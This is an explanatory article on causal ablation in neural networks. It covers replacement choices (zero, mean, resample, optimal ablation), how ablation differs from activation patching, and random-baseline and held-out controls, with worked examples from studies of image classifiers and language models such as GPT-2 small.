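# Causal ablation in neural networks: locating functional components, and why partial and full removal can disagree

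## What ablation measures

Causal ablation is a way to find out what the parts of a trained neural network do. A researcher replaces one part's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs the network again on the same inputs. If the network can no longer do something it could do before, the researcher attributes some of that ability to the ablated part. The method comes from brain research, where physicians have long inferred what a region does from what patients lose after it is injured.

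In machine learning, "ablation" more often means taking a part out of an engineered system to see how much it contributes, which is how Allen Newell used the word in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. In most "ablation studies" today, the developers drop a design feature, such as a type of layer, train a new model without it, and compare the two finished models. That comparison shows whether a model can learn to manage without the feature, whereas causal ablation allows no relearning. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, and then retrained the damaged network. One pass through the training data brought accuracy back to within a percentage point of the original. After repeated rounds of removal and retraining had removed about 80% of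 the layer's filters, accuracy was still within four points. Judging by the retrained networks alone, someone would conclude that the filters hardly mattered, even though the original network depended on them.

### Units, heads and the residual stream

The smallest component that researchers usually remove is a unit, or artificial neuron. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a small filter slides across the image and produces a grid of activations, one for each position, called a channel or feature map. Researchers normally remove the whole channel, since all its entries respond to the same pattern in different places.

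Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from the vectors of some tokens into the vector of another. The MLP block is a small network of units that processes each token's vector separately.

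Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, for each token:

final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

The model turns the last token's final vector into a score for every possible next token. Newer models often have different components inside the blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists several variants, including "mixture-of-experts" versions of the MLP block, but still treats the running sum as the basic picture.

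How much a component adds to the residual stream doesn't determine how much the output will change when the component is removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stream holds just one number of interest, the lead of the right answer over a wrong one. It starts at 0. An early head adds 2, a later head adds 3, and an MLP block subtracts 1, so the final lead is 4. The later head and the MLP block both take the running sum as input, so deleting the early head changes their input too. The final lead would be 2 if their contributions stayed the same, but the later head might now add 5 instead of 3, or it might add nothing. Ablation measures the final lead after all these changes.

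### The effect of a removal

Let M be the set of components that a researcher removes, which may have one member or hundreds. The effect of removing it is

d(M) = performance of the intact network − performance with M removed

Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention in the same way, computing the difference for each input and then averaging over a set of inputs that exercise the behaviour in question. (The result also depends on which value replaces the missing output.)

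Performance has to be a number, and much of the work on language models gets that number from one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A simple procedure solves all of them: list the names, cross out the one that appears twice, and output the other.

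Their main measure is the margin, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the intact model's margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher than the other name in 99.3% of cases. At the average margin, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The correct name's average probability was still only 49%, since other words compete too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent experiment with the same model and task, reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because its scoring was stricter than comparing two names.

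The margin can show damage that accuracy doesn't. If an ablation cuts a sentence's margin from 3.5 to 0.5, the right name still scores higher, so the number of correct answers doesn't change, but d(M) measured by the margin is 3.

A positive d(M) means that the network does worse on average without M, and a negative one means that it does better. Values near zero are the hardest to interpret. The network may not have used M for this task, something else may have made up for the loss of M, or M may have helped on some inputs and hurt on others, so that the effects cancelled in the average. Small effects from removing components one at a time also don't show that the network can do without all of them. In early tests on GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues removed the MLP blocks one at a time, and the model still did well at IOI after every removal except that of the first layer's block. When they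 removed all eleven later blocks together, the model could not do the task.

### From brain lesions to deleted neurons

In 1861 Paul Broca presented the case of Leborgne, a patient who could say little except the syllable "tan", although his intelligence seemed unimpaired and his speech organs worked. At autopsy Broca found damage in the third frontal convolution of the left hemisphere and inferred that this was the seat of articulate language, as *Jackson's Parrot* recounts. In the twentieth century Brenda Milner and colleagues studied H.M., who had severe difficulty forming new memories after surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* uses his case to illustrate the general practice of inferring what an intact region does from the dysfunction that follows damage to it.

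A single deficit is weak evidence, because almost any injury may impair performance on a difficult task. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, which *Methods matter* defines as damage to one area impairing ability A but sparing ability B, while damage to another area impairs B but spares A. Even then, natural lesions are hard to interpret. *Structure–function relationships across scales* points out that their boundaries are often unclear, that one lesion may cover several functional regions, and that the brain may reorganise itself around the damage. Researchers also often lack test results from before the injury.

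Artificial networks remove most of these difficulties. A researcher can delete exactly one unit, test the network on thousands of inputs, then restore it and delete another. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) presented their work at DeepMind as this kind of neuroscience, done more precisely than brain researchers can do it.

The technical paper behind that account, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), examines how much a network depends on individual units, counting a whole feature map as one unit. The researchers trained image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet (a large photograph collection). For some networks they shuffled part of the labels, so those networks had to memorise wrong answers. As they removed more and more units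 in random order, accuracy on the training data fell faster in the networks that had memorised. They suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to hit something in use. They also found a difference without false labels, among 200 networks of the same design trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst.

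Morcos and colleagues also tested the common assumption that highly selective units, such as "cat neurons" that respond almost only to images of cats, matter more to a network. They gave each unit a selectivity index, from 0 for a unit equally active for every class to 1 for a unit active for only one class, and compared it with the damage from deleting the unit. On MNIST the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less, though this effect came mostly from the early layers. The index covers only selectivity for whole classes, and the team left open whether units selective for simpler features behave the same way. Still, the results show that recording a unit's activity can reveal what it responds to but not what the network needs it for.

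Meyes and colleagues followed in 2019 with a much smaller digit classifier, whose first hidden layer had just 20 units. The intact network classified 94.6% of test digits correctly. Removing the 20 units one at a time lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 44.5 percentage points, depending on the unit. The most damaging removal lowered accuracy on 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points each but barely affected several other digits. Removing another unit mainly affected the digit 1. Removing a third lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. The same removal can therefore have a positive d(M) on one measure and a negative d(M) on another, and neither figure is more correct.

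Meyes and colleagues then removed units in pairs. Some pairs did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. In one case, the network misclassified more than half the images of a digit after losing both units, although it had classified those images correctly after losing either one. They interpreted this as redundancy, meaning that the two units carried overlapping information and the network needed only one of them. Improvements could also exceed the sum of the single-unit effects. Removing one pair raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 for removing each unit alone. The layer had only 20 units, so large effects from single units are not surprising, and the exact figures are weak evidence about bigger networks. The pair effects are the more lasting result, because removing units one at a time would not have revealed them.

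### Necessary, sufficient, located

People who report an ablation often conflate three claims: that M is necessary for the behaviour, that M is enough to produce it, and that the behaviour happens in M. Ablating M provides evidence only that it is necessary.

Barez and colleagues express necessity as the share of performance that disappears with M, which is d(M) divided by the intact performance. A value of 1 means that no performance is left. If performance is measured by the margin, the value can exceed 1, because the wrong name can end up ahead. A component that is necessary on the tested inputs may not be necessary on others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a different feature might compensate there. Small changes to the inputs can matter, as in the IOI task, where Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the other name. In one example, "Mary had a good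 day" comes between the couple's trip to the store and the unfinished sentence in which John gives away some milk. Both names then appear twice, so the model can no longer find the answer by ruling out the repeated name. The average margin fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. A component that detects repeated names could be essential on the standard sentences but much less useful, or even harmful, on these.

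To test whether M is sufficient, the researcher does the opposite, keeping M and removing everything else. The two tests can disagree. If a network runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed, each circuit is sufficient but neither is necessary. Each becomes necessary, and neither is sufficient, if the network needs both. A sufficient set also need not be unique. *ApproxBrain* (2026) describes a search through a model built from the wiring diagram of a nervous system, which confirmed that a published circuit of 148 neurons was enough to produce walking. The search also found alternative circuits of 148 and 149 neurons that passed under a looser tolerance, and the model required different neurons when the task changed.

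Readers most want ablation to show where a function is located, but that is the claim it supports least. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording studied a chip that runs old video games as if it were a brain. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked which games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped every game. But some transistors stopped only one game, which might lead someone to announce the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor". Donkey Kong did need that transistor, but Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game.

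The same problem is harder to spot in language models. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found five attention heads in a Qwen model whose removal hurt arithmetic with clock times much more than it hurt other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's normal output while the model processed the question repaired 82% of the damage. To test whether this head told the model to add, Quirke copied its output from an addition question into a subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a control copy from a question that asked for the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying general context between prompts, not a specific instruction to add. The ablation correctly showed that the model needed the head for these questions, but it gave no reason to think that the addition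 happened there.

When M has several members, even the claim that M is necessary for a behaviour can depend on how much of M is removed. Removing half of M may destroy a behaviour that survives removal of the whole set. Other behaviours survive the loss of half the set and disappear only when the rest is removed too.

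## What replaces the removed component

Whether a researcher removes half of M or all of it, some value has to replace each missing output, because the later layers compute with whatever they receive. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that a component's output has no "null" value, so the network may react even to zero.

Researchers usually replace the component's output with one of four values: zero, its average, its value on another randomly chosen input, or a constant tuned to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. None of the four depends on the current input, as ablation requires.

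### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0. In a transformer, a zeroed head or MLP block adds nothing to the residual stream. The method needs no data and works for any set of components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, write it as do(S ← 0), causal-inference notation for holding every component in the set S at zero whatever the input.

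Zero ablation may set a component's output far from anything it normally produces. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a particular input. Only the deviation can carry information about the input to later layers, but zero ablation removes both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit always outputs between 9 and 11, and that the next layer subtracts 10 before using it. The next layer normally uses values between −1 and 1, but after zeroing it gets −10. The network may fail badly even if it did not use the variation between 9 and 11.

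Networks trained with dropout, which zeroes random units at every training step, are an exception. They learn to treat zero as a sign that a unit is missing and to work without it, so zeroing fairly measures the lost information, as Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. But dropout also encourages networks to spread each computation over many units, which makes functions harder to locate.

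Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of inputs. In the example that average is about 10, so the next layer receives roughly 0 after its subtraction, as usual. But the average keeps whatever the outputs share across those inputs. If a head signals "a name comes next" on every IOI sentence, its average over IOI sentences gives the same signal, and mean ablation will not show that the model depends on it. Averaging over ordinary text instead would remove most of that signal.

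An average can also leak information about the current input. Researchers often compute a separate average for each token position, and IOI sentences differ in length. At the last position of the longest sentence, the average is that sentence's own value. Li and Janson avoided this by using a single average for all the later positions, starting from the length of the shortest sentence.

A component may also never produce its average value. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the activations of attention neurons (the individual numbers inside a head's output) in the language model RoBERTa. Most neurons' activations clustered around zero, but a minority's did not, and one example neuron had two peaks, neither at zero. The average of a two-peaked neuron can fall in the gap between its usual values. They proposed "peak ablation",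 which inserts the neuron's most common value instead. Li and Janson explain that the average is the best constant if the rest of the network responds linearly to the component and the researcher measures damage as squared error. Real networks are far from linear, so the average can be a poor choice.

Resample ablation copies the component's output from a run on another, randomly drawn input, so every inserted value is one that the component really produces. But the value carries full information about the wrong input, and it may not fit the sentence around it. The IOI sentences come from several templates, so a value computed at a name in one sentence can be inserted at a verb in another. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little harm on a task with a single template, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later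 year. It did much more harm on IOI.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value. The network may process the input as if it were a different one, or the replacement value may conflict with true information from other components and produce a combination that never arose in training.

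They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, each with its own answer, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed and nothing misleading replaces it, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 50%. The loss, measured as KL divergence (how far the new probabilities are from the intact network's), is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0 and the loss is infinite, even though the classifier needs the component equally in both cases. The inserted value is normal for this component, so checking that replacement values look realistic does not rule out spoofing.

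To learn how much a network depends on a component's information, a researcher wants to measure the effect of deletion alone. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete all the information the component carried about the current input, so any difference in the damage they cause comes from spoofing, where the replacement value gives later layers false information.

### The least damaging constant

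Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's method, replaces the component's output with a constant chosen to minimize spoofing. Let g(a) be the average loss over the task's inputs when that constant is a. The optimal constant a* minimizes g(a). No formula gives a* directly, so they start from the component's average output and improve it with gradient descent, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the constant a*. For fixed constants this is true by definition, because a* minimizes g(a), the expected loss when the component is replaced by a constant a. A random replacement, such as a resampled value, draws a without regard to the current input, so its expected loss is an average of g(a) over the draws. Every value in that average is at least g(a*), so the average is too. The argument fails if the replacement depends on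 the input, since it could then restore some of the removed information.

Any damage beyond g(a*) is therefore spoofing, but g(a*) may include some spoofing too. This happens if every value a component can take points strongly to some particular input, because then no constant will mean "unknown".

Li and Janson measured how large the excess is in GPT-2 small on IOI, removing each attention head and MLP block separately. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which takes the value from a copy of the same sentence with other names in it. Since nearly all the words match, the inserted value rarely clashes with the rest. It does depend on the current sentence, however, so it is not an ablation in the strict sense. (They call such methods "partial ablation", which has nothing to do with removing part of a set.)

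| Replacement | Average loss per removed component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zeroing, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the loss that the older methods measured on this task. Loss here is the distance from the intact model's predictions, so unlike d(M) it cannot be negative, and a removal that improved the answers would still count as damage.

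The choice of replacement value also matters for circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers propose to explain a behaviour. Li and Janson divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 edges, each a connection from one component's output to another's input. They searched for edges that could do the task while all the others carried replacement values. On IOI, with 1,000 edges kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

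Wang and colleagues had worked out a circuit for IOI by hand, and the choice of replacement also changed how it compared with circuits found by automatic search. Under the other replacement methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% lower loss than the manual circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the manual circuit contains most of the important parts, and that spoofing from the discarded edges had made it look worse than it was.

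Another possible explanation, which they acknowledge, is that tuning the constants switches on a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. That is only moderately reassuring, since trained networks often have redundant parts. A small loss under optimal ablation shows that the network can do the task with a well-chosen constant in place of the component, but the network may still use the component when it is there. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the best constants depend on which other parts are missing and must be tuned again for each set.

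### How much the choice matters

Zeroing a component can do less damage than setting it to its mean. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing more and more feature maps, and found zeroing significantly less damaging. They did not establish why, but the networks' use of ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero, suggests a reason. A unit that detected nothing would ordinarily output zero, whereas setting it to its mean keeps it partly active on every input.

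Pochinkov and colleagues removed random halves of the attention neurons in several models. The intact Mistral 7B, a language model, predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero, but to between 17.9% and 27.0% with resampling. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so some of the extra damage may be due to how unusual those inputs were. In an image classifier, the choice among zero, mean and peak mattered less than which neurons were removed. When they removed 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss, so no replacement did the least damage in every test.

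*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) found that zero and mean ablation agreed closely in five of seven language models. The study tested 67 grammatical constructions, such as agreement between subject and verb. For each construction, it identified the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then removed them and checked whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at between 0.988 and 0.999 in the five models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small.

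In the five models with high correlations, the mean activations were around 0.0001 or less, so replacing activations with their means was nearly the same experiment as replacing them with zero. The near-perfect correlations are therefore weak evidence that the results are robust. In GPT2-XL, by contrast, the means were often well away from zero.

Averaged over all seven models, removing the selected units lowered accuracy by about the same amount with either replacement, 7.61 points with zeros and 7.88 with means. But removing the same number of random units lowered it by 1.68 points with zeros and 5.82 with means. The gap between selected and random units was therefore 5.9 points with zeros but only 2.1 with means, a difference that the results for the selected units alone would not have shown. Most of that difference presumably came from GPT2-XL and Gemma, since the two methods barely differ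 in the other models.

Large effects often persist when the replacement value changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points when zeros replaced their outputs and 36.3 when means did. On general tasks, each method lowered the score by about one point. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared how 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small affect factual recall, and the first layer's MLP block ranked first whether the researchers inserted zero, the mean or a value from another input. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions as with zeros.

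Finer distinctions are less stable across replacement choices. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone, then checked how well the ranking picked out backup heads, which matter mainly once other heads have been removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. The choice of replacement can also affect which approximation to ablation a researcher should trust. Some methods avoid ablating every component by estimating its importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that several of these methods did well when the test inserted values from another input but not nearly as well when it inserted zeros.

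The gap between methods also tends to grow with the number of components replaced. When Oskin removed the components found to matter for a prediction, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points. When Oskin instead kept only those components and replaced the others, the result was 33% with zeros and 3% with resampled values. The second test replaces almost every component, so any harm from the replacement values can add up much more.

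### Ablation and activation patching

Activation patching also overwrites a component's output, but with a value from a second input that the researcher chooses deliberately. The researcher runs the network on this donor input, saves the component's output, and inserts it while the network processes a receiver input that calls for a different response. If the network now gives the donor's answer, the inserted output was enough to change the decision. Quirke's transfer of a head's output from an addition question to a subtraction question was a patch of this kind. Patching is deliberate spoofing, since its purpose is to give the network false information. Resample ablation uses the same operation but draws its donors at random, because it aims to remove information.

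People often treat patching and ablation as two ways of measuring one thing, a component's importance. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they measure different quantities. The proof uses a simplified network that chooses between answers A and B according to a single score:

score(x) = rest(x) + b₁·a₁(x) + b₂·a₂(x) + …

Here aᵢ(x) is the level of component i on input x, bᵢ is its weight in the score, and rest(x) is everything else. A positive score means answer A and a negative score means answer B. The donor's correct answer is A and the receiver's is B, so the receiver's score starts below zero when the network is right. Khemais calls the receiver's score its margin.

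Patching component i takes away its level on the receiver and adds its level on the donor. Ablating it only takes away the level on the receiver. The receiver's score therefore changes by

- bᵢ·(aᵢ(donor) − aᵢ(receiver)) after a patch
- −bᵢ·aᵢ(receiver) after an ablation

Patching a component measures the effect of the difference in its activation between two inputs, while ablating it measures the effect of the activation's absolute level on one of them. How much an ablation changes the activation therefore depends on the input. The size of the patching effect does not limit the size of the ablation effect, or the reverse.

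Khemais gives an example with two or more identical components. Each has weight 1, level 1 on the donor and level −½ on the receiver, and the receiver's score starts at −1. Patching any one component adds 1 − (−½) = 1½, which raises the score to +½ and changes the answer from B to A. Ablating any one component adds only 0 − (−½) = ½, which leaves the score at −½ and the answer at B. A researcher would therefore judge each component decisive from patching alone but dispensable from ablation alone.

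The components can be removed only one at a time without changing the answer. If three components together contribute −1½ to the receiver's score of −1, the rest of the network must contribute +½. Ablating all three therefore leaves a score of +½, which flips the answer.

Patching and ablation can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a component has weight 1 and level −2 on both inputs, a patch replaces −2 with −2 and changes nothing. Replacing the level with zero raises the receiver's score from −1 to +1 and flips the answer, although the component does nothing to distinguish the two inputs. Zero ablation removes this constant output, which mean ablation would leave in place. Khemais's formula for ablation assumes a replacement of zero. If the replacement were the component's average level across the two inputs, the score would move by half the contrast. In the example with levels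 1 and −½, it would rise by ¾ to −¼, still not enough to flip the answer.

The simplified network assumes that removing one component doesn't change what the others contribute. This is rarely true of real networks, but it shows that an ablation can have a small effect even when nothing compensates for the removal. Researchers often attribute small effects to compensation by later components. In this example, the effect is small because the other components already contributed enough to produce the same answer.

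Khemais also looked for the mismatch in small transformers trained on a recall task, in experiments that included nested removals with opposite effects. Each prompt listed pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and a token. The marker showed whether the token was the key itself or a coded version that the network had to decode, using a fixed code, before looking up the value. In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP block flipped the answer in 85% of test pairs. Ablating the weights behind the same output left 57% of the answers to coded prompts correct. Nearly all the wrong answers came from looking up the coded token without decoding it, so the network had lost the decoding step but could still look up values.

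Khemais proves that, for a single component, editing weights and editing activations give the same result when they remove the same directions, so the choice between them does not explain the difference. Redundancy might explain it, as in the worked example, but the search found only one component in this network whose patch was enough to flip the answer. Ablating the block also spoils 43% of the answers, so the network does rely on it.

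## Random baselines and other controls

A drop in performance after an ablation may have little to do with which components the researcher removed. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) zeroed 126 randomly chosen neurons, about one in ten thousand, in one test on the language model Qwen3-8B. The score on Math500, a set of competition-style problems, fell from 94.2% to 63.8%. Scores on general knowledge and on simple arithmetic in several languages rose slightly, and the coding score fell by less than two points. If someone had picked those 126 neurons for a reason, such as strong activity on equations, they would have seemed to have discovered neurons for advanced mathematics.

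To guard against this, researchers compare the named set M with other sets of the same size:

1. Ablate M and record the damage, d(M).
2. Draw N random sets, each with as many components as M.
3. Ablate each random set on the same inputs, with the same kind of replacement value, and record the damage.
4. Count the random sets that did at least as much damage as M, and compute

p = (1 + number at least as damaging) / (N + 1)

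The formula treats M as one more random set. If M were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all N + 1 sets, so it would come first with probability 1/(N + 1). This is the smallest possible p. With 5 random sets it is 1/6, which is very weak evidence. With 20 it is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and with 320 it is 1/321 (about 0.003).

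Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, used 500 random sets. They studied a network trained to remove noise from photographs of churches, and gave it 35 pictures, each containing two patches of the same colour that look different to people because of their surroundings. Activity at a layer in the middle of the network also differed between the two patches, and they treated this difference as the illusion signal. From the 512 channels in an earlier layer, they selected the 140 whose average difference between the patches was at least half as large as its standard deviation across pictures.

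Zeroing the 140 selected channels reduced the signal by 43.8%. Zeroing 140 random channels reduced it by only 4.7% on average over 500 draws. The middle 95% of draws ranged from a 28.2% reduction to a 21.4% increase, so a single random set would have been a poor baseline. The p-value was 0.008, so only three or four of the random sets reduced the signal as much as the selected set did. If the draws came from all 512 channels, each random set also contained about 38 of the selected channels on average, which would make a low p-value slightly harder to obtain.

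### Selecting and testing on the same data

That p-value may be too low, because Ranka and Chopra selected the channels by their response to the same 35 pictures on which they measured the ablation. Some channels may have qualified because of quirks in those pictures, and removing those channels would weaken the signal on those pictures but not on new ones. Random sets of channels don't have this advantage, and drawing more of them doesn't correct for it.

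The usual remedy is to select the set on some inputs and test it on others. In a leave-one-out test, Ranka and Chopra selected channels on 34 pictures, measured the effect of ablating them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every picture. The median reduction in the signal was 21.8%, half the original figure, though the signal still fell for 32 of the 35 pictures. When they divided the pictures into five groups and held out one group at a time, the median reduction was only 8.7%, and the signal fell in four of the five groups.

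Ranka and Chopra attribute the shrinkage to selection bias, but that is probably not the whole explanation. All 140 channels qualified again in every split, so the held-out tests must have removed much the same set each time. The original 43.8% is also an average, whereas the held-out figures are medians. They used medians because some held-out pictures had almost no signal before the ablation, which produced extreme percentages. A reduction of 21.8% would lie inside the range covered by 95% of the random sets, but the random figures come from all 35 pictures together. The random sets would have to go through the held-out procedure too to show whether the held-out effect is special.

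Held-out inputs also have to be more than altered copies of inputs already used. Ranka and Chopra used a collection that includes a mirror image of every picture, but they left the mirror images out. With the mirror images included, the measured reduction was 89% larger.

Selection bias is a particular risk when units are chosen by how much damage their removal does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied image classifiers that recognise 365 types of scene. For each type, they repeatedly removed the remaining unit whose loss reduced accuracy on that type most. The first five removals lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average and the first ten by more than 40, while random removals made almost no difference. A search like this will do somewhat more damage than random removal even if the units differ only by chance.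 Chance alone could easily produce a small gap, though probably not one of 40 points.

Researchers comparing methods can fix the set of components to remove before running any of the methods. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier relied on. For each image, they identified the channels that supported the classifier's answer by removing channels until the answer's probability had halved. They then removed those same channels when scoring every method, so no method could affect the choice.

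### Matching more than the number

Random sets of the same size as M may still differ from it in ways unrelated to the function under study. M may sit in a layer where any damage is serious, or consist of components with unusually large weights. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted how much removing it reduced both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-affected scene type. A set that happens to contain units with large weights would therefore tend to cause more damage than ordinary random sets, whatever the researcher's reason for choosing it.

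Ji and colleagues ran several stricter controls. They count each row or column of a weight matrix in the attention and MLP blocks as a neuron. They gave a model four prompts (general knowledge, mathematics, coding and a non-English problem) and selected the neurons that were among the most active in their matrix on all four, which they call keystone neurons. They then zeroed a growing share of this list until the model's performance collapsed. This took 90 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,077 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

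For comparison, they removed equally many neurons at random from the whole model, at random from one type of matrix at a time, or from among those with the largest weights. The scores are percentages:

| Neurons removed | Llama, general knowledge | Llama, mathematics | Qwen, general knowledge | Qwen, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Random, whole model | 70.6 | 48.6 | 74.5 | 68.8 |
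| Random, one matrix type | 70.2–71.8 | 45.0–49.8 | 74.0–79.5 | 62.8–76.4 |
| Largest weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 45.2 | 10.8 |
| Keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Matching by matrix type made little difference, so the keystone neurons' effect doesn't come from being in an especially sensitive kind of matrix. Weight size mattered much more. In Qwen, removing the neurons with the largest weights cut the mathematics score by 86%, so on that test the keystone neurons differ from them only in degree. In Llama the same removal cut the score by about 40%, so the keystone set stands out more clearly. Ji and colleagues also removed increasing numbers of random neurons from Llama, and had to remove about 144,000, some 10% of the total, before all the scores reached zero.

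A test score of zero can overstate the damage to a model. In Qwen3-8B, removing 126 keystone neurons also reduced every test score to zero, even on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, and the random removal raised it to 17.2. The model could still predict text fairly well, so it had probably stopped giving answers in a form that could earn marks. Llama's ability to predict text did collapse, with perplexity rising from 11.8 to 522.

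Ji and colleagues chose the keystone set by activity, but none of these controls consists of other highly active neurons. An experiment in Wilam's *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) suggests that activity can matter too. Wilam looked for the MLP units in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B that respond to each Python construct, such as the "for" loop. For each unit, Wilam compared the average activation where "for" begins a loop with the average where the word has another role, for example inside a comment, then divided the difference by the unit's ordinary variation at that kind of position in a program. The construct's "carriers" were the 5% of units with the largest values, 7,373 in all.

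In a cruder version, Wilam measured ordinary variation over all positions together, which lets in units whose activations are large merely because of the word's position. Removing the units selected this way raised the model's loss by 0.73 more than random removal did, compared with 0.40 for the careful selection, even though the cruder selection was less specific to the construct.

Another kind of control tests whether individual units are the right things to remove. A random rotation turns a layer's units into new directions, each a blend of many units, without losing any information. If removing one of these blends does the same kind of damage as removing a unit, the unit is not special. Zhou and colleagues included random rotation in their experiments in 2018, after earlier work found that single units match recognisable visual concepts better than random directions do.

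### Random sets with a long tail

Many studies summarise the comparison with random sets as a z-score:

z = (damage from M − average damage from random sets) / standard deviation of the random damage

A z-score is easy to interpret if the random results follow a bell curve. In the illusion study it was 2.70, which on a bell curve would correspond to a p of 0.0035. Counting the random sets gave 0.008, more than twice as much. (A z-score of 2.70 also implies a reduction of about 39%, not 43.8%, so the two figures apparently come from slightly different calculations.)

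Wilam found a more serious problem in OpenCoder. Most random sets did little damage, but a few did a great deal because they happened to include units the model depended on heavily. The standard deviation kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so it could not serve as a unit of measurement.

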